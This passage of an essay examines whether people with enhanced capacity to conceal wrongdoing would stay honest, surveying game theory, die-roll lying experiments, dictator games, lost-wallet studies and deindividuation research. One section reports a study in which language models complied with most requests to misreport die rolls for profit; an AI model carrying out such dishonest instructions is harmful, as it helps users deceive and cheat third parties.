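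A smaller change would be enough. If p is 0.8 and half the population are cooperators, they lose their advantage once q passes about 0.27, which is when the ratio of p to q falls below 3. That threshold rises as the share of cooperators shrinks, reaching 11 when they are one person in ten. It falls as their share grows, but never below 2, so if p stays at 0.8, deceivers who succeed 40% of the time do at least as well as cooperators in any population. At the original ratio of 4, cooperators need to make up more than a third of the population to keep their advantage. If people tend to copy whoever is doing better, a society that falls below that share will lose the cooperators it still has.

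The inequality uses the same q for everyone, but an augmented person might be much better than her neighbours both at deceiving people and at seeing through them. Constraint would serve her best if nobody could ever exploit her and other cooperators always recognised her when she was honest. She would then average 1/3 + r/3 by being constrained and 1/3 + 2rq/3 by being straightforward, where q is now her own success rate at fooling cooperators. So even under these conditions, she does better as a deceiver once she can fool more than half of the cooperators she meets, however many cooperators there are.

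Independence weakens the argument in another way. Suppose she could get 0.6 instead of 1/3 without anyone's cooperation, and the other payoffs stayed the same. Cooperation would then add very little, and she could lose more to an exploiter. With r at 0.5, the threshold would rise from 3 to 15, so even the original ratio of 4 would be far too low.

Critics have also doubted that Gauthier's argument works for ordinary people, mainly because it may be worth having a disposition and still not worth acting on it. Once the other baker has kept her price and the fair is nearly over, a constrained baker could undercut her and lose nothing. Gauthier thinks it rational to keep the agreement even then, because being the sort of person who keeps agreements made this one possible. Davis reports that Gauthier compares the case to threats. A person known for carrying out threats even when doing so hurts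 her has more success with them. But if a threat fails, carrying it out may only harm her, and many people would call that irrational.

Davis adds a third character, who behaves like a constrained maximiser but cheats only when it can have no later consequences. He tests her in a prisoner's dilemma. If both prisoners keep quiet, each serves 4 years, and if both confess, each serves 16. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves 20. In a population with equal numbers of the three types, constrained maximisers serve 13.3 years on average, straightforward maximisers 16 and Davis's occasional cheats 10.7.

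Davis seems wrong to say that she would win even if everyone's type were completely visible, because her whole record is that of a constrained maximiser. Someone who could see her character would see her readiness to cheat as well as her record, and would not trust her. His figures depend on her fooling every constrained maximiser, so that q is 1. But she is a realistic picture of a clever deceiver, because people judge character largely from past conduct, and hers would be spotless until she cheated on the occasion that mattered.

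Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's reasoning works only for a single chooser who joins a population of people who simply follow rules, and that it needs very demanding assumptions when two people are both choosing rationally. This limitation is serious for most purposes but matters less here, because the first augmented person would be close to the case Franssen allows, one unusually calculating individual among people who mostly keep their agreements out of habit. Gauthier's comparison would apply to her reasonably well, and it would favor cheating if she deceived people well enough.

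Translucency may also help explain why people cooperate in experiments where cheating would earn them more money. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) proposes a model in which people cooperate because they think others may detect an intention to cheat. If the model is right, some apparently selfless cooperation is a form of external restraint, and it should disappear in someone who knows her intentions do not show.

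### How each answer fares against the three escapes

The table covers a person who has only one of the three escapes at a time. Hume has two rows because his remark about knaves who get caught and his remark about knaves who keep their secret rely on different things.

| Answer | What the wrongdoer loses | Concealment | Impunity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plato | Order in her soul | No effect | Removes the fear of others, but not the disorder | No effect |
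| Hobbes | Allies | Fails if she can cause others' mistakes | Holds | Fails |
| Hume on knaves who get caught | Reputation and trust | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Hume on secret knaves | A good opinion of herself | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Gauthier | Partners for cooperation | Fails once q is high enough | Holds | Threshold rises |

Impunity does surprisingly little to weaken the case for being just. Hobbes's reply to the Foole and Gauthier's inequality both rely on exclusion, and people can refuse to deal with someone they could never arrest. Impunity does weaken Hobbes's state, which relies on punishment. Concealment and independence weaken the case much more, because people cannot exclude someone they wrongly trust, and someone who needs nothing from them will not mind being excluded.

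Plato's answer and Hume's remark about secret knaves hold however capable the wrongdoer becomes, but the two philosophers disagree about how greater intelligence would affect her character. If, as Plato believed, knowledge of the good makes people love it, a more intelligent person with the right education should have stronger inner restraint. Hume thought reason alone does not motivate anyone. On his view, a more intelligent person would get better at pursuing whatever she already cared about, which supports the premise that augmentation does not by itself strengthen inner restraint. Plato's warning about gifted people with a bad education also supports this premise.

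Power can wear away people's good opinion of themselves, even when that opinion needs no audience. Hume gives the example of the emperor Nero, who had his mother Agrippina killed. Nero knew every relevant fact, but flattery and a long history of enormous crimes had hardened him against the feelings that other people have about such an act. Someone whom nobody dares to contradict could become hardened in the same way without ever deciding to.

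An augmented person might also be able to change her feelings deliberately. Hume asks us to imagine a man with full power over his own disposition, who must choose which desire to build his happiness on. Hume thinks he should choose benevolence, because it is pleasant to feel, pleasant to remember and earns other people's goodwill. The first two advantages would remain even if nobody knew what he had done, so a kind person who gained this power would have good reason to keep her kindness. But a knave could use it to remove his last traces of guilt, and Hume admitted that he could not convince a man who felt none.

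## What people do when they cannot be identified

Glaucon expected that anyone who could cheat safely would do so, while Hume thought honest people would dislike treachery too much to cheat. Since the 1990s, economists and psychologists have tested this by giving people a chance to lie about small sums of money, or keep them, without anyone finding out. Because these experiments recreate concealment, the chance of discovery in the cost model, p, is close to zero, and a person should take the money whenever it is worth more to her than avoiding her guilt, g.

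### Private die rolls

In *Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008) asked students in Zurich to roll a die in private and enter the first number they rolled on a computer. A report of 1 to 5 paid that many Swiss francs (about $0.80 each at the time), and a 6 paid nothing. The experimenters stayed out of the room and told the students to roll again as often as they liked, so nobody could check a student's report against the die. But a fair die lands on each number a sixth of the time, so the experimenters could measure how much the group lied by comparing all the reports with those odds.

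Of the 389 students who took part for the first time, 6.4% reported a 6, which paid nothing, so they had no reason to lie. Since a die lands on 6 one time in six, honest students made up about 6 × 6.4%, or 39%, of the group. Students who cared only about money would always have claimed 5 francs. 35.0% of the group claimed that amount, and after a correction for those who really rolled a 5, at most 22% were cheating as much as they could. The remaining students were neither always honest nor always claiming the maximum. Many of them seem to have lied to claim 4 francs, the amount 27.2% of the group reported.

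Perhaps they stopped at 4 because a 5 would have looked suspicious to the experimenter. To test this, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi gave other students an envelope of five coins. The students took the coins they claimed to have won, sealed the rest in a second envelope and dropped it into a box at the door, so nobody could know how much each of them had claimed. Of these students, 33% took all five coins, compared with 29% of those whose envelopes the experimenter could trace, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experimenter's opinion seems to have mattered little, although groups of about 140 may be too small to reveal a modest effect. Some students may have disliked looking greedy to themselves. When 34 others could choose any payment from 0 to 5 francs, with no die and no rule to break, five of them still took less than the maximum.

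The most worrying result comes from 111 students who happened to take part in two sessions. The last row of the table gives the share of the possible gain from lying that each group took, calculated from its average report. That average would be 2.50 francs if everyone were honest and 5 francs if everyone claimed the maximum.

| Reported payoff (francs, baseline scale) | Fair die | All 389 first-timers | 111 returners, first visit | 111 returners, second visit |
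|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 7.2% | 9.9% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 11.6% | 13.5% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 12.6% | 12.6% | 9.0% |
| 4 | 16.7% | 27.2% | 20.7% | 25.2% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 35.0% | 31.5% | 52.3% |
| Share of possible gain taken | 0% | 41% | 26% | 61% |

By their second visit, the students had seen that a high report had no consequences. If this is why they lied more, some of their earlier honesty came from fear of being caught. But they may also have become more cynical about other people. Students who knew the experiment guessed that 48% of others had claimed the maximum, while newcomers guessed 28%. Not everyone changed, though. The first-visit reports of the 25 students who reported low numbers on their second visit had looked much like rolls of a fair die, and from this Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimate that at least 35% of the returning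 students were honest regardless.

Many other researchers have repeated the experiment. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies in which more than 44,000 people in 47 countries privately rolled dice or flipped coins. On average, people took 23% of the possible gain from lying, and even in the countries with the most lying they took only about half. In experiments that asked for many coin flips, where a long run of wins would expose a cheat, fewer than one person in 20 claimed to win every time. People also did not lie more as a session went on, even over 60 reports. That result seems to conflict with the one from Zurich, but someone making 60 reports in a row has not yet learned whether anybody will question them afterwards.

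It is harder to estimate how many people lie than how much they take. In *The Truth About Lies*, Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig analysed 565 experiments and estimated that about 52% of people lied in die-roll tasks and 30% in coin-flip tasks. They call the 52% an upper bound because it comes from people who rolled the worst number and so had the most to gain. The tasks also differ in that someone who loses a coin flip must lie outright to win anything, whereas someone with a low roll can add a point or two.

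*Meaningless Means #3*, a post on the blog Data Colada (Joe, Leif and Uri, 2023), questions whether such averages mean much. One experiment in which "everybody lied" counted only people who had chosen a game that made sense only for cheats. Another, which offered a Lindt chocolate for reporting the right side of a coin, appeared in the data 48 times because researchers had run three versions in each of 16 countries. In a third, 12 Franciscan nuns reported no 4s or 5s, the two best-paid numbers. The chance of that with honest reports is below 1%, so some of the nuns may have lied to their own disadvantage. Nuns may also believe that God is always watching them. Gerlach and colleagues corrected the errors and got averages of 50% and 30%, nearly the same as before, but agreed that the averages depend on which experiments researchers happened to run.

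### Larger temptations

In the data that Abeler and colleagues collected, people lied about as much when they could gain $50 as when they could gain a few cents. If g were a fixed amount, as in the worked example earlier, more people would have lied as the reward rose. Perhaps guilt grows with the amount taken, or many honest people never weigh the money. Either explanation is more encouraging about augmented humans than a fixed g, which a large enough reward would always outweigh.

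The effect of higher rewards on dishonesty varies by task. Gerlach and colleagues looked at 33 studies that randomly assigned people to higher or lower rewards. Higher rewards made no clear difference to cheating on die rolls, coin flips or a puzzle task in which people marked their own answers. They did increase lying in sender–receiver games, where one participant can mislead another about which option pays better, though the increase did not depend on how much larger the reward was. *Collaborative Dishonesty*, a meta-analysis of joint cheating with 10,923 participants, found more dishonesty when the financial incentives were high, and also when no third party was harmed.

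### Dictator games

People show less restraint about keeping money for themselves, which need not break any rule, than about lying. In a dictator game, one person, the dictator, receives money and decides how much to give a stranger, who has no say. In a 1994 experiment, Robert Forsythe and colleagues gave students $10 to divide, and about a fifth kept everything. The experimenters knew who the dictators were, but the recipients did not.

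In *Preferences, Property Rights, and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (1994), Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues used a double-blind design, which hid each dictator's choice from the experimenters too. Each dictator took an unmarked envelope to the back of the room and opened it inside a cardboard box. Most envelopes held ten dollar bills and ten blank slips of paper. The dictator removed ten pieces in any combination and sealed the rest inside, so every envelope came back equally thick. A few envelopes had held only blank slips, so a recipient who got nothing could not be sure that a dictator had chosen to keep the money. About two-thirds of the dictators who had money kept all of it.

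Later researchers found smaller effects or none. Gary Bolton, Elena Katok and Rami Zwick reported in *Dictator Game Giving* (1998) that hiding choices from the experimenter did not reduce giving. Franziska Barmettler, Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder found the same in three games in *Big Experimenter Is Watching You!* (2012). Hoffman's elaborate procedure, with its boxes and blank slips, may have suggested to students that the researchers expected them to be selfish, or made them doubt that the recipients existed.

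Two other changes to the dictator game have reduced giving more. In *Hardnose the Dictator* (2002), Todd Cherry, Peter Frykblom and Jason Shogren had dictators earn the money by answering test questions. When their choices were also double-blind, about 95% gave nothing. In *Natural-Field Dictator Game Shows No Altruistic Giving* (2013), Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer had a stranger give casino chips to people at Las Vegas bus stops and mention that they could share them with someone else waiting there. None of those who were unaware of the experiment shared any. Much of the generosity in laboratories may therefore come from people knowing that they are being studied.

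Many of the people who kept everything would probably not have stolen from the other person. An augmented person might likewise refuse to steal or lie but do nothing to help people who could no longer demand anything from her.

### Lost wallets

Alain Cohn and colleagues ran a much larger test outside the laboratory for *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019). Their assistants walked into banks, hotels, museums, post offices and other public places in 355 cities in 40 countries. They told an employee at the counter that they had found a wallet in the street, asked the employee to deal with it, and left. They handed in more than 17,000 wallets, which were transparent cases holding a key, a shopping list and business cards with the owner's name and email address. Some also held the equivalent of about $13.

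Employees contacted the owner about 40% of the time when the wallet held no money and 51% when it did. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets holding about $94. The rate there was 46% with no money, 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger one. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet with more money would feel more like stealing, which fits the idea that guilt grows with the amount taken.

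The results also cast doubt on Glaucon's appeal to what everybody would expect, since they show that a common belief in other people's selfishness can be wrong. Cohn's team surveyed members of the public, who expected fewer people to return the wallets as the money increased. Professional economists predicted better, but they also failed to foresee that more people would return them.

The employees could still be seen, however. They were at work, sometimes beside colleagues, and someone knew where the wallet had gone. Cohn's team found no sign that security cameras or the presence of other people explained the results, but an employee might still have worried that the owner would come and ask for the wallet.

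Employees in China contacted the owners of fewer than one in ten of the wallets without money, among the lowest rates of any country studied. Critics objected that people in China rarely use email for such purposes. Qian Yang and colleagues repeated the test in ten Chinese cities for *Unraveling Controversies over Civic Honesty Measurement* (2023), and also checked what happened to the wallets. Only about a quarter of the employees sent an email, but the researchers recovered more than three-quarters of the wallets. An employee who keeps a wallet safe until someone asks for it does less for the owner than one who emails her, but has not stolen it. Cohn's ranking of countries therefore partly reflects how people communicate. The comparison between wallets with and without money is more reliable, because employees in the same country handled both kinds.

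### Pictures of eyes and dim rooms

If people stay honest because they feel observed, even a false sense of being watched might improve their behaviour. Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and Gilbert Roberts tested this with an honesty box in a university coffee room for *Cues of Being Watched Enhance Cooperation in a Real-World Setting* (2006). People paid nearly three times as much for their drinks in weeks when the price list showed a picture of eyes instead of flowers, but the study covered only one room over ten weeks. Stefanie Northover and colleagues combined many later experiments in *Artificial Surveillance Cues Do Not Increase Generosity* (2017) and found no overall effect on giving. Keith Dear, Kevin Dutton and Elaine Fox reviewed studies of littering, theft and similar behaviour in *Do "Watching Eyes" Influence Antisocial Behavior?* (2019) and estimated that eyes reduced it by about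 a third. Pictures of eyes may discourage some petty wrongs, but the evidence is too limited to support a general claim about honesty.

The evidence on darkness is weaker still. In 2010 Chen-Bo Zhong, Vanessa Bohns and Francesca Gino reported three experiments in which darkness made people less honest or less generous, even though it did not hide them. In one, 84 students scored their own answers to a number puzzle and paid themselves 50 cents for each one they marked correct. In a room with 12 lights on, 24% overstated their score, compared with 61% in a room with four lights on, where people could still see one another. In the other two, students wearing sunglasses gave a stranger about a third less money than students wearing clear glasses, although they dealt with the stranger only by computer. The researchers proposed that people feel less visible to others when they see less themselves.

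These are large effects from slight changes, measured in groups of 50 to 84 people, and such results often shrink or disappear when others repeat the experiments. Harvard University has since concluded that Gino committed research misconduct in other papers, and revoked her tenure in 2025. She denies falsifying data. The darkness paper was not among the four in the original allegations, but two of its three experiments took place at the university where she then worked. Liu (2024) reports in *Towards a More Honest World*, a doctoral thesis at Kyushu University, that darkness promoted dishonesty in a coin-toss task, which gives the idea some independent support, but not enough to rely on.

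Honesty research as a whole has had similar trouble. Rahwan (2022) notes in *Dishonesty* that some influential findings failed to replicate and some rested on fabricated data. The die-roll results are more secure because dozens of separate teams have obtained them.

### Cheating through a machine

A person coupled closely to AI would often act through it, and acting through a machine seems to weaken inner restraint. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked 597 Americans to report ten die rolls and paid them one cent for each point reported. Always reporting a six would earn 60 cents, about 25 cents more than an honest person could expect. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the others had a machine report them. A second study had 801 participants, and those offered a machine could decline it.

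| Who reported the rolls | How participants gave instructions | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | None needed | About 95% |
| A machine | Stating which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| A machine | Choosing example data for it to learn from | About 50% |
| A machine | Setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The results were nearly the same in both studies. The 95% is much higher than the 39% in Zurich, probably in part because Köbis and colleagues could check each report against a record of the roll. Gerlach and colleagues found less lying in tasks that allow such checks. The 15% may be too low, since it counts only people who turned the dial all the way to accuracy. Someone who left it in the middle may have been hedging or thought a compromise was reasonable.

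Even so, the drop is too large for these details to explain. Using a machine changed how plainly people had to spell out the lie, but it did not hide the lie any better, because the researchers could read every instruction. In the cost model, delegation lowered g while p stayed much the same. However, people did not seem to seek out the chance to be less explicit. In the second study, about half of them chose to delegate, whichever form of instruction was offered.

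Most people now instruct AI systems in ordinary language, which is closer to stating a rule than to adjusting a setting. When 390 people wrote such instructions, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people asked no more of it from machines than from human helpers. About half of the human helpers refused requests for full cheating, although they would have earned more by complying. In the working-paper version, Köbis and colleagues report that the language model Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of such requests, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 98%. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls to the end of each instruction worked better than general reminders about honesty or any other remedy tested. Newer systems have replaced all four models and may refuse more often, but the ban worked best because it named the exact offence, and nobody can list every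 offence in advance.

A wrongdoer who needs human helpers has to find people who will not refuse. Someone with capable, obedient machines does not need to find such people. She may never have to put the wrong into words, even to herself, if she only sets a profitable goal and the machine finds a dishonest way to reach it.

Delegation sometimes makes people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* uses a game in which a group must contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. As the title indicates, people cooperated more when they acted through artificial agents. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) describes an experiment in which observers held a person more responsible for a bad outcome when her teammate was an AI than when it was another human. A person caught cheating through AI could therefore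 still lose her friends and customers, even though she would have felt less guilt beforehand.

### Whether fear of discovery keeps people honest

Premise 1 is too strong, at least for small temptations, if it means that day-to-day fear of getting caught keeps most people decent. People who could lie safely gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained, and people were more likely to return a wallet when it was worth more to keep. But Glaucon was partly right. In Zurich, neither fully honest people nor complete cheats were a majority, and many people took a little more than they were due.

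Still, a few wrongdoers whom nobody could identify in advance would be enough to support the conclusion about augmented humans. If even one person in 20 takes everything whenever it is safe, a group of 100 augmented people would probably include several. Nobody could identify them from a single die roll, since an honest person may also roll the winning number.

All of this evidence comes from experiments with small prizes. At the time of Rahwan's work, the largest reward in the usual laboratory tasks was $50, and her own experiments offered financial professionals up to about $140. Honesty that holds for prizes from a few cents to $50 might also hold for a fortune, but nobody has tested this, and the shepherd stood to gain a kingdom. People can also use a large prize to support a cause, which may make them feel obliged to do wrong to win it.

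Most of the experiments also last only a few minutes and offer one chance to cheat, whereas an augmented person would have such chances every day for decades. Results from the students who returned to the Zurich laboratory suggest that restraint can weaken with experience. Nobody knows whether it would keep weakening or whether the people who stayed honest both times would remain honest.

Some participants must also have doubted that they were really anonymous. To the extent that this doubt kept them honest, the experiments overstate inner restraint, and a person certain of her concealment would behave worse. The experiments may also understate restraint, because a die roll pays out a researcher's money and has no obvious victim, so people may treat it as a game. Gerlach and colleagues found that the share of liars was about 15 percentage points lower in field experiments than in the laboratory,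 after allowing for other differences. But in one field study described by Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, people who took newspapers from an unattended box paid on average only a third of the price.

Hiding one person's identity also differs from making them anonymous in a crowd, or from letting them do wrong openly when nobody can retaliate. The experiments cannot test the other reading of Premise 1, that decency is a habit formed in childhood, because a few minutes of secrecy would not undo such a habit.

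## Deindividuation: anonymity inside groups

The students who rolled dice in private acted alone and knew what they were doing, but people in a crowd may be in a different state of mind. In *The Crowd* (1895), the French writer Gustave Le Bon argued that each member's conscious personality fades and a collective mind takes over. If he was right, hiding among others both lowers the chance of discovery (p in the cost model) and weakens guilt (g).

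### From Festinger to Zimbardo

Leon Festinger, Albert Pepitone and Theodore Newcomb tested the idea in the laboratory in 1952. They used "de-individuation" for a state in which members of a group pay no attention to one another as individuals and do not feel singled out. They expected the state to reduce inner restraint and to be enjoyable.

*Deindividuation* (Vilanova, Beria and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which students at the University of Michigan read an invented report claiming that most people deeply resent at least one parent, and that those most reluctant to admit it hate their parents most. The students then discussed their own parents in groups, and afterwards tried to remember who had said what. Groups that made more mistakes had said more hostile things, and their members were keener to meet again. This is only a correlation, and a heated discussion may be harder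 to remember. The invented report had also presented hostility as the honest response.

In 1969 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo proposed a longer list of causes, including anonymity, shared responsibility, excitement, sensory overload and altered consciousness. He thought these made people observe themselves less and care less about what others thought of them. To test this, he put participants in groups of four and asked them to give electric shocks to a stranger, an actor who received none. Half the groups sat in a dim room with their faces and clothes covered, and nobody used their names. The others wore large name tags. The anonymous participants held the shocks for longer, and their opinion of the stranger had no clear effect on the duration.

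Zimbardo then repeated the test with Belgian soldiers, each in a separate cubicle, and got the opposite result. Hooded soldiers gave shorter shocks than identifiable soldiers did. The hooded soldiers also felt more tense, and many said they would rather have been with their group. Zimbardo concluded that anonymity inhibits aggression when it makes a person feel isolated and self-conscious.

### Halloween in Seattle

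For *Effects of Deindividuation Variables on Stealing Among Halloween Trick-or-Treaters*, Diener, Beaman and colleagues (1976) observed 1,352 children who called at 27 houses in Seattle. A woman told each child to take one sweet, then left the room. A bowl of pennies and nickels stood near the sweets, and an observer watched through a peephole. At some houses the woman first asked the children's names and addresses and repeated them aloud. At others she asked nothing, so their costumes kept them anonymous. With some groups she also said she would hold the smallest child responsible for any missing sweets.

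The table covers 1,039 children. It leaves out those who came with a parent and those who came in groups so large that the woman stayed in the room.

| Situation | Who gave a name | Children | Share who stole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | The child | 40 | 7.5% |
| Alone | Nobody | 42 | 21.4% |
| In a group | Everyone | 384 | 20.8% |
| In a group | Nobody | 297 | 57.2% |
| In a group, smallest child responsible | Everyone | 57 | 10.5% |
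| In a group, smallest child responsible | Only the smallest child | 139 | 27.3% |
| In a group, smallest child responsible | Nobody | 80 | 80.0% |

Some of the group effect came from copying. When the first child in an anonymous group stole, at least one other child also stole in 83% of cases. But the first children had nobody to copy, and 57.7% of those in anonymous groups stole, compared with 21.4% of anonymous children who came alone.

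Diener and colleagues also found that anonymity had a significant effect only in groups, but this is weak evidence that nobody can be deindividuated alone. Only 82 children came alone, and three of the 40 who gave their names stole, compared with nine of the 42 who did not. The rate was nearly three times as high among the anonymous children, as it was in groups, but with so few children the difference could have been chance. Children who go out alone on Halloween may also differ from those who go with friends.

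The results from groups in which the smallest child was held responsible do not look like a loss of self-control. When only that child had given a name, the group stole about half as often as ordinary anonymous groups, even though the other children were still anonymous. Some of them probably did not want to get a friend or a younger brother into trouble. When nobody had given a name, the child held responsible could not be caught either, and four in five children stole.

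### Self-awareness and calculation

Later versions of the theory emphasized self-awareness more than anonymity. In a 1976 experiment by Diener and Wallbom, students were supposed to stop work on a word test after five minutes, but the experimenter stayed away for ten. Of those who faced a mirror and heard a recording of their own voice, 7% kept working past the limit, compared with 71% of those who heard strangers' voices and could not see themselves. Such a large effect from such a slight change warrants the same caution as the results on dim rooms.

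In 1982 Prentice-Dunn and Rogers distinguished two ways a situation can release aggression. In the first, which amounts to concealment, people who know that nobody will hold them to account may think over the consequences and decide to act aggressively. In the second, people absorbed in a group, with loud music and dim lights, may stop monitoring themselves. Each condition made male students more aggressive, but Prentice-Dunn and Rogers counted only the second as deindividuation.

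Teaching materials often blur this difference. The revision site tutor2u cites a 1981 survey as support for deindividuation. The survey asked North American university students whether they would commit rape if they could not be caught, and according to the site, 35% said yes. Their answers are some evidence of how concealment like that of the ring of Gyges might tempt people, but a student who calmly answers a survey has not lost self-awareness.

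### The social identity model

Stephen Reicher, Russell Spears and Tom Postmes set out a rival account in 1995, the social identity model of deindividuation effects. In their view, a person has a personal identity and several social ones, such as a nationality or a profession, and the situation determines which is uppermost in her mind. When a group identity is uppermost, anonymity hides the differences between members, so they see themselves more as members and follow the group's norms more closely, whether those norms are cruel or kind.

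Spears and Postmes (2013), in *Group Identity, Social Influence and Collective Action Online*, describe an early test from 1990. Psychology students learned what psychology students typically thought about various topics, then discussed those topics by computer, either in separate rooms or face to face. The experimenters told some that the study was about psychology students as a group, and others that it was about differences in personality. Students in separate rooms who thought of themselves as psychology students conformed most to the typical view, while isolated students who thought of themselves as individuals moved away from it.

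That experiment made members anonymous to one another. Anonymity to outsiders instead lets a group act on norms that outsiders would punish. In a study by Reicher and Levine, students who were anonymous to staff were more willing to endorse things that students accepted but staff did not, such as copying from a friend's essay. They still did not endorse cheating in an exam, which students themselves rejected. The Halloween study also concerned anonymity to an outsider, since many children in a group probably recognised one another under their costumes.

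Johnson and Downing (1979) had shown earlier that the effect of anonymity can depend on what people are wearing. They dressed some participants in robes like those of the Ku Klux Klan and others as nurses, and asked them to choose shocks for a stranger. The participants dressed as nurses chose weaker shocks, and anonymity widened the gap, mainly by making them gentler still. This suggests that Zimbardo's hoods may have encouraged cruelty partly because of what they looked like. Participants may also have guessed from the costumes what the experimenters hoped to see. *Does the cowl make the monk?* (2023), an experiment with 40 people, found that participants withheld slightly more shocks in a Red Cross uniform than in their own clothes (41.6 against 38.3 on average), but that a military uniform made no significant difference.

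Postmes and Spears combined 60 studies in *Deindividuation and antinormative behavior* (1998). According to Vilanova and colleagues, group size, anonymity among members and reduced private self-awareness had only small and inconsistent effects on behaviour that breaks society's general norms. Being anonymous to people outside the group increased such behaviour more consistently. The clearest pattern was that people in supposedly deindividuating conditions conformed more to the norms of the situation, whereas the older theory predicted that they would respond less to the situation.

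Postmes and Spears helped develop the social identity model, which came out best, so independent tests of it carry extra weight. The model can also become circular if researchers infer a group's bad norms from its bad behavior. The better experiments avoid this by establishing the norm beforehand, as the one with psychology students did. With that safeguard, the model explains the evidence better than a general loss of restraint does. It accounts for the gentleness of participants dressed as nurses as well as the cruelty of those in hoods, and perhaps even for the Michigan students, who had just read that honest people admit to resenting their parents.

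In *Disputing deindividuation*, Reicher, Spears and colleagues (2016) conclude that a badly behaved group improves when its norms change, and that treating its members more as individuals will not solve the problem. The Halloween results suggest that this goes too far. Asking children for their names cut stealing in groups by almost two-thirds, without any attempt to change their views on taking sweets.

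### Anonymity online

Online, people can belong to a group without showing their faces or giving their names. Huang and Li (2016), in *The Effect of Anonymity on Conformity to Group Norms in Online Contexts*, combined 13 articles and found an average correlation of 0.16 between anonymity and conformity. This supports the social identity model, but anonymity accounts for less than 3% of the variation in conformity. The correlation was 0.33 when anonymity meant that members could not see one another. It was also higher when participants knew of an outside group (0.22) than when they did not (0.10).

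Evidence on online aggression is more mixed. Association for Psychological Science's *Who Is That?* describes a 2016 experiment by Zimmerman and Ybarra using an unwinnable game. Anonymous players became more aggressive when they had seen others behave aggressively, as the social identity model predicts. But players also wrote more aggressively about anonymous partners than about partners they could identify, which can be explained without a hostile group norm. A survey that followed college students over an academic year found that those who felt hidden online were more likely to report bullying people there.

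Eye contact may restrain people more than being identifiable does. In a 2012 Israeli study, pairs of people arguing by computer were often abusive even when they used their real names or could see each other from the side. They were much less abusive when a video link let them look each other in the eye. Part of what restrained them was probably the other person's visible reaction, which someone harming people from a distance through machines would rarely see.

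### One augmented person and a group of them

A lone augmented person whom nobody can catch is concealed but not deindividuated, because she is not lost in a crowd and may be highly aware of herself. Deindividuation theory therefore gives no reason to expect her inner restraint to weaken, and Zimbardo's results with isolated soldiers suggest it might even grow stronger. She could still do wrong after calculating that it was safe. The prediction would change if her implant overloaded her senses or altered her consciousness, since Zimbardo listed both as causes of deindividuation.

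According to the social identity model, she would act on whichever identity was foremost in her mind. If she thought of herself as a doctor, she might keep to medical ethics with nobody watching. If she thought of herself mainly as unlike everyone else, she would follow her own standards and might move away from other people's, as the isolated psychology students did. The model does not predict how good her own standards would be.

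A dozen augmented people who worked together would know one another well and still notice one another as individuals, so they would not be deindividuated by Festinger's definition. Diener and colleagues used the idea more broadly, to cover groups of friends whom an outsider could not identify. On that version of the theory, the dozen should behave worse together than any of them would alone.

The social identity model predicts that the conduct of a group of augmented people would depend on their shared norms. Anonymity towards everyone else would free them to act on those norms, and the constant presence of unaugmented people would remind them that they were a separate group. If they prided themselves on protecting the unaugmented, they might be more trustworthy together than apart. If they regarded the unaugmented as pests, they could do terrible things and feel little guilt, because they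 would be breaking only outsiders' rules. The group would still forbid some acts, just as the students rejected exam cheating.

This could happen even if they were not anonymous to one another. Postmes, Spears and colleagues (2005), in *Individuality and Social Influence in Groups*, distinguish groups whose members adopt a ready-made identity from groups whose members build one from their own contributions. Huang and Li report that anonymity strengthened norms in the first kind and weakened them in the second. The first augmented people would have no ready-made identity to adopt, so they would probably have to build one, and knowing one another personally should strengthen its norms.

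Shared norms also change how many people are likely to cheat. A hundred augmented people acting separately would probably include a few complete cheats, but in a close group, behaviour tends to spread. In about nine out of ten Halloween groups where the first child stole nothing, no other child stole either. When the first child did steal, most groups had at least one more thief. A hundred augmented people with strong common norms might therefore include no thieves or a great many, and testing them one at a time, away from the group, could fail to show which.

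## What people do when they are known but cannot be punished

People who cannot be punished can still be found out, whereas a Halloween costume or a private die roll hides who did what. In the cost model, impunity removes only the punishment (s). The chance of discovery (p), lost cooperation (f) and guilt (g) stay the same.

### Fair offers with and without a threat

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, so a selfish proposer would offer as little as possible. Real proposers usually offer much more. They may want to be fair, worry about what the experimenter thinks of them, or fear rejection.

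In 1995 Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick tested whether the experimenter's opinion or the threat of rejection mattered more to proposers, in an experiment described in *Dictator game giving* (Bolton, Katok and Zwick, 1998). Proposers had $4 to divide and chose either an equal split or one that favoured themselves, which ranged from $2.20 against $1.80 to $3.80 against $0.20. Some played an ordinary ultimatum game in view of the experimenter, and others played it with their choices hidden from him. The rest played an "impunity game", also in view of the experimenter, in which a responder who rejected an unequal split lost her own share while the proposer kept his.

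Each version had ten proposers and ten responders, who changed partners every round for ten rounds. The last column covers the final five rounds.

| Version | Experimenter could see choices | Responder could punish an unequal split | Games in which the proposer took the larger share and the responder accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | Yes | Yes | 30% |
| Ultimatum, choices hidden | No | Yes | 46% |
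| Impunity | Yes | No | 100% |

Hiding the choices made a modest difference. When responders could not punish, nobody in those rounds offered an equal split.

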